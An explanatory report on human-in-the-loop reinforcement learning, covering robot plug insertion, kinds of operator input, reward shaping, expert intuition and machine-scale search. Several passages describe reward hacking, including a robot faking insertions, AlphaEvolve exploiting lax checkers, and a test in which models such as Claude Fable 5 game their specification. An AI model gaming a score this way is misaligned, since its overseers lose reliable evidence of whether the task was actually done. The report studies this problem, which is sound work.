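# Human Judgement and Machine Scale in Reinforcement Learning: Who Should Do What, and What Happens When the Human Is Slow, Inconsistent or Mistaken

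## Background: how people take part in training a learning machine

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that bring the most score over time. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that people take part from start to finish, because somebody has to choose the problem, decide what the machine can sense and do, define the score, and judge when the result is fit to use. Textbooks usually leave these people out and describe the machine as learning alone. In human-in-the-loop RL, a person's input also changes what the machine does or learns while it trains. In this report, the learner is the machine and the operator is the person who guides, judges, corrects or stops it.

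### A robot arm and a plug

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used a system called HIL-SERL to train a robot arm to pick up a loose USB cable and push the connector into its socket. Their set-up illustrates the basic terms of RL.

The state is the learner's information about the situation at one moment: images from two cameras on the wrist and one at the side, the position and speed of the gripper, and the forces at the wrist. The action is the next small movement, which can shift or rotate the gripper in any direction, plus a command to open it, close it or leave it alone. The learner picks a new action ten times a second, and an attempt lasts at most 120 steps, or twelve seconds. The reward is 1 if the connector ends up in the socket and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for needless gripper movements.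 An image classifier with 96% accuracy detects whether the connector is in the socket. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (Schoettler, Nair and colleagues, 2019) uses a neater test for its USB plug, giving a reward of 1 when the electrical connection is live.

The policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, in this case a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

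E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the USB task γ was 0.98. A success after 40 steps is therefore worth 0.98⁴⁰, about 0.45, at the start of the attempt, and a success after 100 steps only about 0.13. Slow insertions cost the learner something even though no line of the reward mentions speed. Luo and colleagues credit discounting for part of their robot's pace. It took 6.7 seconds on average, against 13.4 for a policy that imitated a comparable amount of human data, and it succeeded in 100% of tests against 26%.

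A reward that comes only at the end leaves a puzzle about the hundred movements before it. Which of them helped? The value function deals with this. It estimates the total future reward to expect from a state, or from an action taken in it, written Q(s, a). Training pushes each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's action there. If a downward push completes the insertion, that push is worth 1. The nudge that lined the plug up is then worth 0.98, the movement before it 0.96, and so on back towards the starting position.

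All of this depends on the learner reaching the socket at least once. Exploration means trying actions whose value is still unknown, and exploitation means repeating those that have worked. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) explain in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that an effective learner has to compromise between the two. A common way to explore is to add random noise to each movement the policy proposes.

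### Why trial and error alone struggles

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons why fully autonomous learning is often infeasible, all of which apply to the plug robot: real problems are complex, rewards are hard to specify, and some outcomes are too dangerous to explore.

Random movements rarely insert a plug. Schoettler and colleagues found that a positioning error of one millimetre can produce consistent failure, and even a well-aligned plug needs a firm push to overcome friction. Attempt after attempt earns zero, so the value function has no success to spread back to earlier steps. Adding noise to the movements can lower the odds of getting through a narrow gap, so Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) removed it from their learner in *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning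 and Demonstrations*. They also describe how the plug slips off and comes to rest against the outside of the socket. The arm must then lift, move across and come down again, but every nearby movement earns the same zero, so nothing in the reward favours lifting. An operator can lift the arm out, and about ten such corrections were enough for the learner to succeed. The versions of RL that they tried without demonstrations solved none of their three connector tasks.

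HIL-SERL shows the same dependence on people. When inserting a memory card, the system succeeded in 0% of tests after training with no human input, 48% after training with 200 recorded demonstrations, and 100% when an operator also made live corrections. The need for live help varies with the task, since demonstrations alone were enough to reach 100% on flipping an object in a pan. The USB experiment of Schoettler and colleagues gives some evidence that a robot can learn to insert an easy plug unaided. The learning curves show plain RL solving the task in about twice the time that assisted methods took, but in the final tests it succeeded only 16% or 44% of the time, depending on the algorithm. Unaided learning may well be possible in principle, but it is often impractical on a real arm, where every attempt takes time and causes wear.

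An obvious remedy for rare rewards is to reward partial progress, but such rewards are difficult to specify. Schoettler and colleagues tried scoring each camera image by its resemblance to a picture of the finished insertion. Plain RL sometimes learned to lower the plug in front of the socket or behind it, where the image looked about right even though the plug was not inserted. This is usually called reward hacking, which means that the policy earns a high score without doing the job. A hand-built score based on distance and force sped up early progress but made the full insertion harder to learn, possibly because it gave the policy competing goals. Taylor recalls two older cases, a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat in a video game that got stuck in a loop of rewards and never completed its task. Rewarding only the finished insertion avoids these problems, but the policy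 then almost never receives a reward.

A robot can also cause damage as it explores. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) worked with industrial connectors that have a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres, and they warn that contact can easily produce destructive forces during exploration. They added a layer beneath the learner that allows up to 30 newtons of force in free space and lowers the limit to 5 once the plug touches something. Fixed limits like these cover hazards that an engineer can foresee and measure, but other hazards require a person to watch. In the robot training that *ALOE* (2026) describes, a person monitors each attempt and takes over when the robot is about to drop or damage a phone.

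### Five kinds of human input

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, list four things that people can give a learner during training: evaluative feedback, advice about actions, preferences and demonstrations. Work on real robots adds a fifth, taking the controls. For the plug robot they look like this:

- A demonstration is a complete performance of the task by the operator, who steers the arm through an insertion while the system records every state and action.
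- Good/bad feedback is a verdict on something the learner has just done, such as a button press when the plug moves closer to the socket.
- A comparison is the operator's statement of which of two behaviours is better, for instance which of two recorded insertions was gentler on the pins.
- An intervention is a moment when the operator blocks the learner's action or takes over control for a time, perhaps because the plug is about to scrape across the circuit board.
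- Advice or rules are guidance on how to act, anything from "lift before you search" to a programmed spiral search around the expected position of the socket.

Different ways of teaching a learning machine make different demands on the operator. Taylor notes that a pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, while a layperson can still give good/bad feedback or say which of two flights looked better. Assistance also differs in timing. In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) distinguish planned assistance, which arrives at a set time, from interactive assistance, which can arrive at any time while the learner operates. Rules are usually planned assistance, and factories already rely on them. According to *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), current robots often insert connectors using spiral or similar searches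 whose settings come from human experts.

Working systems combine different kinds of human input. In *SHaRe-RL*, a script handles the approach and the reset, and the learner controls only two sideways directions and one rotation during the insertion. The operator records demonstrations first and later holds down a button to take over. In *RLIF* (2023), the operator takes control of the arm by touching a 3D mouse, and the system assigns a negative reward to the step just before the touch, so the same movement is both an intervention and negative feedback. HIL-SERL assigns no such penalty and stores the operator's movements alongside the demonstrations.

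### Shaping the learning, or sharing the decision

The phrase "combining human and machine" covers two arrangements. In one, human input shapes the learning and the finished policy then works alone. In HIL-SERL, for example, the operator's share of time in control fell to zero over the course of training, and the robot achieved its 100% success rates with no one controlling it. In the other arrangement, people and machines both contribute answers while the system is in use. The plug robot might insert the easy connectors itself and call a person for the awkward ones. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework of roughly this sort, in which people and partly autonomous robots divide the work during deployment.

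Each arrangement needs its own test. An experimenter can find out whether human input improved the learning by removing the operator and measuring the policy. Testing whether shared decisions are worthwhile requires keeping the operator and checking whether the pair does better than the better of the two would alone, a property called complementarity. A bad correction during training can stay in the policy and reappear in thousands of later insertions, whereas a bad shared decision spoils one plug. An operator who leaves when training ends also cannot catch any later mistakes.

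A human operator can intervene to prevent an accident and teach the learner at the same time. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a simple grid world where some squares contain lava. When the learner tries to step into the lava, the operator blocks the move, leaves the learner where it was and gives it a penalty at least as large as the −200 for entering lava. The penalty makes the learner less likely to try the same move again.

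### Slow, inconsistent and mistaken operators

So far, this section has described an operator who is quick, consistent and correct. *GAINS* (2026), a robotics paper on learning from imperfect interventions, criticises earlier methods for assuming this, when real interventions are often delayed, inconsistent or noisy. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats human corrections of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad. An operator can be slow, inconsistent or mistaken, and it helps to consider these faults separately.

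A slow operator gives input after the moment it concerns has passed. Someone who needs one second to grab the controller after the plug begins to tilt is already ten actions behind. An inconsistent operator responds differently to the same situation, such as by praising a gentle sideways nudge on one attempt and marking it as bad on the next. A mistaken operator is repeatedly wrong in the same direction, as when a misleading camera angle leads someone to steer every plug towards the left edge of the socket.

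Slow, inconsistent and mistaken feedback can look identical to the learner, since each may attach a bad mark to a good movement, but they need different remedies. More feedback from the same person tends to average out inconsistency but only reinforces a mistake. Slowness is partly unavoidable because human feedback always refers to something that has already happened. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that it may refer to one state or to a whole sequence of states.

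### From reward buttons to robot controls

Cobot, one of the first systems with a person in the loop, was a software agent whose reward function many users created together, according to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi. Sophie's Kitchen, an online research game, let people criticise a simulated learner's behaviour and direct its attention by pointing at objects on the screen. In TAMER, another early method, a person watched the learner and gave it a number as its reward. Human feedback later reached a mass audience through language models. According to Retzlaff and colleagues, ChatGPT's training in 2022 fitted a reward model to human feedback and then optimised the language model against it, so that a program could judge outputs in place of a person. In robotics, human operators overrode the robot's actions, occasionally in the 2021 connector experiments of Luo and colleagues and routinely in HIL-SERL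 in 2024.

By 2026 a robot no longer had to learn a task from scratch. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) began with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. That model handles the easy parts of a task, and a small RL learner refines the last, most delicate part. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that learning to insert an Ethernet plug took 15 minutes of robot data and two hours in all. Half of the resulting insertions were faster than every human-steered demonstration. HIL-SERL failed to learn the same task, which takes hundreds of control steps; the USB task in HIL-SERL's own experiments allowed at most 120. *BEE* (2026) builds on this line of work by training a separate model on the operator's corrections, and reports higher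 success with fewer interventions on three real tasks. In the Ethernet experiment, a person still decided when the RL learner should take over from the large model, could take the controls when it got stuck, and labelled every attempt a success or a failure.

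## What human judgement contributes: heuristics and inductive reasoning

The jobs left to a person in the Ethernet experiment require several kinds of knowledge. Labelling an attempt requires knowing the goal. Freeing a stuck arm requires prior knowledge of how plugs and sockets behave, and often a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb that is easy to apply and usually right, such as "lift before you search". The operator may also know something the learner cannot observe, for instance that the cable has caught behind the bench, out of the cameras' view.

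People acquire much of this knowledge by inductive reasoning, which means drawing a general conclusion from a few cases with the help of what they already know. Suppose a plug jams three times, each time in the morning and with the cable twisted to the left. The jams fit the rules "a twisted cable causes jams" and "plugs jam before noon" equally well, but a person prefers the first because of their experience with cables. Machine learning researchers call a tendency to favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well an inductive bias. Every learner that generalises has one. A machine gets its inductive bias from the design of its network and from any earlier training, and a person can add to it by supplying a heuristic.

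### The goal

A robot learning to insert a plug can find out from experience what each push does, but not whether the result is good. Two factories could use identical arms, with one operator wanting fast insertions and the other wanting as little wear on the pins as possible. The best policies would differ even if the images and force readings were the same. A person has to specify which result is wanted, because more data would not reveal it.

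People quickly guess a goal that someone else has set, and they can guess wrong. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a very simple game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in empty space. The thirty people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' guess would have been right in most games with a princess, but this game's designers had chosen a different goal.

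### Prior knowledge of how the world works

In their main experiment, Dubey and colleagues measured how much such assumptions usually help. They built a browser game with platforms, ladders, spikes and an angry pink enemy, in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door. They told players nothing about the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways, each meant to remove one kind of prior knowledge, while keeping the layout, reward and shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people played each version.

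| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy and fire for the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
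| As with the filled space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among many dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this visual knowledge masked at once | 20 | 40 |

The plain blocks took away semantics, the knowledge of what a thing is. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With plain blocks only 42 of 120 did, so players had been using the pictures to work out what to do first. Hiding the blocks among dummies hurt performance more, because players could no longer assume that each distinct object was worth visiting. That assumption is a heuristic about where to search, and in this game it mattered more than knowing what a key is for.

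With everything masked, players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the experimenters raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, so a typical person might need even longer than the average. Yet in this version things still fell downwards and the left arrow still moved the character left. Other versions turned gravity sideways or reversed the arrow keys, and players took about 3 minutes to finish each one. The experimenters themselves struggled to finish a version that combined the masked pictures with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

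To test whether the redrawn games were simply harder to make out, Dubey and colleagues trained an RL agent on a smaller game with similar changes, since the full one was too hard for the agents of the time. The agent earned extra reward for exploring the unfamiliar. Masking the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the uses of platforms made no significant difference to its performance, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. The agent thus had one of the players' assumptions built in, and it did worse when that assumption failed. The results are averages over successful training runs only, so they overstate how well the agent did, but they do support the claim that the players were hindered by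 the loss of their prior knowledge rather than by less clear images.

In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million.

### The gap on unfamiliar games has closed

That thousandfold difference applies to a learner that starts from nothing and no longer describes the best AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, puts a player into an unfamiliar turn-based game and scores how few actions it needs compared with first-time human players. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but no list of objects, rules or stated goal. The best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

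By September it had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in a set-up where the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. With the benchmark's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, the best score was 62.7%. In the December results, reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with retained reasoning and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2%. Some of the earlier gap between people and machines was therefore due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this point about GPT-5.6, whose score tripled when it retained its reasoning and condensed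 long histories.

The human standard in these comparisons is fairly demanding because it leaves out people who failed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. In one game, sp80, only two players completed all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

Prior knowledge still matters. Models like these train on an enormous amount of human writing before their first game, so they very likely start with much of the knowledge that players of the platform game had. That knowledge still comes from people, but no operator has to supply it during the game. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so a model soon gets confirmation when it guesses the goal correctly. A robot arm in a factory gets no such confirmation about wear on the pins. A small RL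 learner that starts from scratch, as many robot learners do, still lacks nearly all the knowledge that the game experiment masked.

### Turning a rule of thumb into a reward

The obvious way for an operator to give such a learner the heuristic "closer is better" is to add a bonus for every step towards the goal, but this can fail badly.

Take a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4. The learner starts on square 0 and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit on square 4, which ends the attempt. The discount factor γ is 0.98. Now add a bonus of 0.1 for each step that brings the learner closer to the exit, with no charge for stepping away. A learner that walks straight out collects about 0.39 in bonuses and 0.94 for the exit, or 1.33 in all. A learner that steps forward and back forever collects 0.1 on every second step, which comes to

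0.1 × (1 + 0.98² + 0.98⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 2.53.

The best policy under this reward never leaves the corridor. Taylor's bicycle, riding in its circles, is a more elaborate relative of this learner.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. It goes by the name of potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

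r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A step to a better state now earns a bonus, and a step back costs roughly what the step forward earned. Over a path of three steps, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the learner arrives and −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The terms for s₂ cancel in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the path never ends, the discount shrinks the term for the latest state to zero in the limit. If the path ends, the designer removes that term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

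In the corridor, suppose the potential is −0.1 times the distance to the exit, so it rises from −0.4 on square 0 to 0 on square 4. The first step forward earns a bonus of 0.98 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = 0.106, and the step back earns −0.092. The discounted bonuses total 0.4 whether the agent walks straight out or steps back and forth forever. With the exit reward included, the totals are 1.34 for leaving and 0.40 for staying, so leaving is better by 0.94, the same margin as without the bonuses.

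If the exit had a potential of −5 instead of zero, reaching it in four steps would subtract a further 0.98⁴ × 5, or about 4.6, from the learner's return, and the learner would do better to stay in the corridor.

The bonuses cannot change which policy is best, even if the potential is badly chosen. But a bad potential can slow learning a great deal, and a sensible one may not speed it up. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) point out in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm still uses the original discount factor and still explores to work out the distant consequences of each action. With a perfect potential, looking one step ahead would be enough to identify the best action, but the algorithm has no signal that it can stop there. In their simulated robot tasks, shaping did worse than the plain reward. They suspect this was partly because shaping changed the scale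 of the rewards, to which popular algorithms are very sensitive.

### Letting the heuristic replace foresight

Cheng and colleagues propose a method that gives the heuristic more influence. Here the heuristic is a function h(s), a guess at the total future reward available from state s. Their method mixes this guess with V(s′), the learner's own estimate for the next state, so that the usual training target r + γV(s′) becomes

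r + γ[(1 − λ)h(s′) + λV(s′)].

The mixing coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, a tenth of the next state's value comes from the heuristic and nine tenths from the learner's own estimate. Rearranging the terms gives an ordinary RL problem with a blended reward, r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), and a smaller discount factor, λγ. (If an action can lead to several states, h(s′) stands for the average over them.)

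The smaller discount factor saves work by reducing how far ahead the learner must look. A common measure of this distance is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. With λ = 0.9, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the horizon to 1/0.109, or about 9 steps. A reward 50 steps away then counts for 0.3% of its full value instead of 61%, so the learner can nearly ignore it and rely on the heuristic to account for distant rewards. Cheng and colleagues note that the experience a learner needs can grow with the square of the horizon, or faster. If it grows with the square, shortening the horizon from 100 steps to about 9 reduces the experience needed by a factor of about 119, at least in theory.

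Their method raises λ towards 1 as training proceeds, so the heuristic guides the early search and then fades out. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to reach a target and got no reward for getting closer. The heuristic, which an engineer might write in one line, scored each position by its distance from the target. The plain algorithm and potential-based shaping both struggled, while the guided learner reached the best performance much faster. Results varied on four other simulated robots, where the heuristic came from earlier training data. The gain was small for one robot, and the heuristic may have led to a worse final policy for another. The experimenters also tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task, which a user with a real robot would also have to do.

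### What a bad heuristic costs

Unlike potential-based shaping, this method changes the problem while λ is below 1, and a bad heuristic can then change the answer. Cheng and colleagues put a limit on the damage. If the heuristic is never wrong by more than ε about the best achievable future reward, then even a learner that solves the shortened problem perfectly may lose up to

ε × (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)².

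For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the bound is 119ε. The shorter horizon also cut the need for experience by a factor of 119, because both factors are the square of the ratio between the two horizons. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once the heuristic's error reaches 0.85. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller.

How a heuristic ranks the states matters more than the size of its error, since adding the same amount to every state's score changes nothing. Cheng and colleagues show this with a row of ten squares where a small reward lies to the left and the better route, to the right, begins with a penalty. They computed one heuristic from the returns of a short-sighted policy and another from the returns of random wandering. Random wandering earned less from the starting square, but its scores rose and fell across the row in much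 the same way as the true values. The learner found the best route with these scores even when λ was 0.5 or below, but never found it with the short-sighted scores at λ = 0.5.

They also define a property that protects against one kind of error. A heuristic is improvable if, in every state, at least one action satisfies

r(s, a) + γh(s′) ≥ h(s).

A heuristic is improvable if looking one step ahead from any state finds an option at least as good as the heuristic's score for that state. The true returns of any policy pass this test, because the policy's own next action is such an option. An exaggerated score fails it. If every square in the corridor is scored at half its true value, except square 1, which is scored at 5, the best move from square 1 is worth only about 0.48, so the heuristic is not improvable there. With λ = 0.9, the learner receives a bonus each time it enters square 1. Stepping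 in and out forever earns 2.39, while walking to the exit earns 1.26, so the learner circles again.

An improvable heuristic can still mislead. The short-sighted scores in the row of ten squares pass the test because they are the returns of a real policy. But they undervalue the squares along the best route, and the test detects only scores that are too high. An engineer who has to guess should probably guess low, and should take particular care with the states that a good solution is likely to pass through.

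### Information the learner cannot observe

A learner can be given goals, background knowledge and heuristics before the operator leaves, but it cannot be given the operator's view of the situation. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) ask when a finished policy still needs a person, and conclude that this depends on what the person can see.

Their example is an invented clinic where a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician knows the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth. The machine knows only the corticosteroid level, because the other two are private. Four kinds of patient are equally common, and for those with a low corticosteroid level the chances of good health are:

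| Patient | Without the drug | With the drug | Physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood, wealthy | 0.2 | 0.9 | Withhold |
| Good mood, poor | 0.9 | 0.2 | Give |
| Low mood, wealthy | 0.8 | 0.3 | Give |
| Low mood, poor | 0.3 | 0.8 | Withhold |

The two treatments look identical in the machine's data, since each gives good health 55% of the time on average, and more data on these patients would not separate them. The physician averages only 25%, because this physician picks the wrong treatment for every kind of patient. But since the error is perfectly regular, a machine that is given the physician's intended choice and does the opposite gets 85%.

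Over a long simulation, the machine alone earned a total reward of 12,162, about the same as choosing at random. The physician alone earned 4,649, and the machine that took the physician's intention into account earned 19,650. Zhang and Bareinboim also limited how often the machine could consult the physician, and the benefit rose roughly in proportion to the share of time allowed. The total reward was 13,023 when the machine could consult the physician a tenth of the time and 18,736 when it could do so nine tenths of the time.

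More generally, if the person's decisions depend only on things the machine also observes, the machine can discard the advice and lose nothing. The advice may carry information found nowhere else in the machine's data if those decisions depend on something hidden from it. Access to the advice never makes the best possible policy worse, and it can make it better even when the person is usually wrong.

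This result assumes that the machine has already learned how the physician's intentions relate to the patients' health, or has enough records to learn it, and that the physician keeps deciding in the same way. A real doctor who noticed the machine reversing every decision might start to decide differently, and the old relationship would no longer hold. Real advice is also less regular than a rule in a simulation, and the result doesn't account for the time it takes to ask for it. Still, the example shows that an operator's intuition can be informative without being right.

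### When intuition is right

Most systems with a human operator do not decode advice this way. They take a correction at face value, so the operator's intuition does need to be right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when intuition tends to be right. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the skill of people such as fireground commanders, but they largely agreed on two conditions.

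Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition can be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions reasonably well, because there are physical signs of how a fire is about to develop and a commander soon learns whether he or she read them correctly. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, since people can feel just as sure of one that has no basis.

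By this standard, the same operator can be reliable about one part of a job and unreliable about another. Someone steering a USB plug sees within seconds whether a nudge worked, and plugs behave much the same way each time, so a few hundred insertions should give the operator a good feel for the alignment. The operator may be just as confident about how much force the pins can take over years of use. But if worn connectors come back months later, or go to a different department, the operator has had no feedback that could correct that opinion.

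## What machine scale contributes, and whether it makes human knowledge unnecessary

An operator may get a good feel for inserting a plug after a few hundred tries, but a machine can practise some tasks millions of times. Computing power also brings two other advantages that people often fail to distinguish from practice. A machine can compare a great many moves, programs or proofs before choosing one, and it can apply the same rule every time without tiring. A machine can have one of these advantages without the others. A pocket calculator, for example, applies the same rules every time but does not practise or search.

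AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, allows a rough comparison of practice and search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Before each move it simulated 1,600 continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. Training then brought the network's choice of moves closer to those the search had favoured, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. A better network improved the next search, which gave the network better targets. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

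A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. The same network playing without any search rated 3,055. That is still very strong, close to the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion, so practice had taught the network a great deal. Searching at the moment of play added more than 2,000 points. (Search had also supplied the training targets, so the two contributions don't separate cleanly.)

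### A formula that beats the expert it copies

Psychologists measured the value of uniformity long before AlphaGo. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinicians, who had looked at personality-test scores for 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was neurotic or psychotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of eleven test scores,

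predicted judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁,

with the weights that best reproduced that clinician's own judgements. The fitting made no use of the true diagnoses. Yet the formulas' correlation with those diagnoses averaged 0.31, against 0.28 for the clinicians themselves, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This technique is judgemental bootstrapping: a simple formula, fitted to an expert's judgements, replaces the expert.

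Robyn Dawes collected further cases in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The figures below are correlations with the true outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
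| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A copy can beat the original because it leaves out the original's inconsistency. Suppose an expert's judgement is the formula's output plus random noise, perhaps from tiredness or from the last case the expert happened to see. Let m be the formula's correlation with the outcome, and R its correlation with the expert's judgements. If the noise has nothing to do with the outcome, then

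expert's accuracy = R × m.

With R = 0.8 and m = 0.5, the expert scores 0.40 and the formula scores 0.50, because the formula applies the expert's policy without the noise.

The column of random weights complicates this explanation. Dawes drew the weights at random, fixing only their signs, so that higher test marks, for example, always counted in a student's favour. These formulas did about as well as the fitted ones, and often better. So the exact weights an expert gives to each piece of evidence may matter little. The expert's valuable contributions were choosing the evidence and knowing whether each item counted for or against, and a machine could then do the adding up.

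Uniformity also has drawbacks. If a clinician always gives too much weight to one score, the fitted formula will do the same for every patient. The formula also leaves out whatever the expert knows beyond its inputs. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. In that case the expert's departure from the formula contains information, and the equation above no longer holds.

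### People write the test and the machine searches

A wide search needs a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. For a growing class of problems, people write a program that scores candidates and leave the machine to find one that scores well.

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023), is an early example. One problem in the paper is to choose as many points as possible from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. Lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and at most four can be chosen. In eight dimensions it has 6,561 points, and the largest set known before FunSearch had 496.

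The researchers wrote a checker that rejects any set containing a line and otherwise returns the set's size. They also wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line, but they left out the function that assigns the priorities. A language model wrote versions of that function, the checker scored them, and the system put some of the best back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on. After about a million attempts, FunSearch found a set of 512 points.

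AlphaEvolve, from Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. By 2026 general-purpose models were running this kind of search themselves. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which models such as Claude Fable 5 modify an image classifier so that it trains as quickly as possible.

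| System | What people supplied | What the machine supplied |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | The problem, the checker, the frame and a trivial first priority function | New priority functions |
| AlphaEvolve | The problem, the scoring program, a starting program and markers for the parts open to change | Changes to the marked code |
| Image-classifier test | The set of images, the 94% accuracy target, the single graphics chip and a starting network | Changes to the network and its training |

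In each case people decided what counted as better, and a wide search tends to find any gap between the score and what they meant. The title of the image-classifier test reports both record speed and specification gaming, which is another name for reward hacking. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). The system readily exploited loose scoring programs, for instance by offering an answer valid only because the checker tolerated small numerical errors. They also got better results when an expert put advice into the prompt, so human knowledge helped guide the search as well as define the score.

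### The argument that human knowledge becomes a ceiling

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that advice of this kind is at best a temporary help. The essay draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers put effort into encoding what experts knew, and then lost to simpler methods that used more computing power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

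1. Computing power keeps getting cheaper.
2. Search and learning improve with more computing power, while hand-coded knowledge grows only as fast as people can write it down.
3. Hand-coded knowledge helps at first, but it complicates a system and makes extra computing power harder to use.
4. Given enough time, search and learning therefore overtake systems built on human knowledge.

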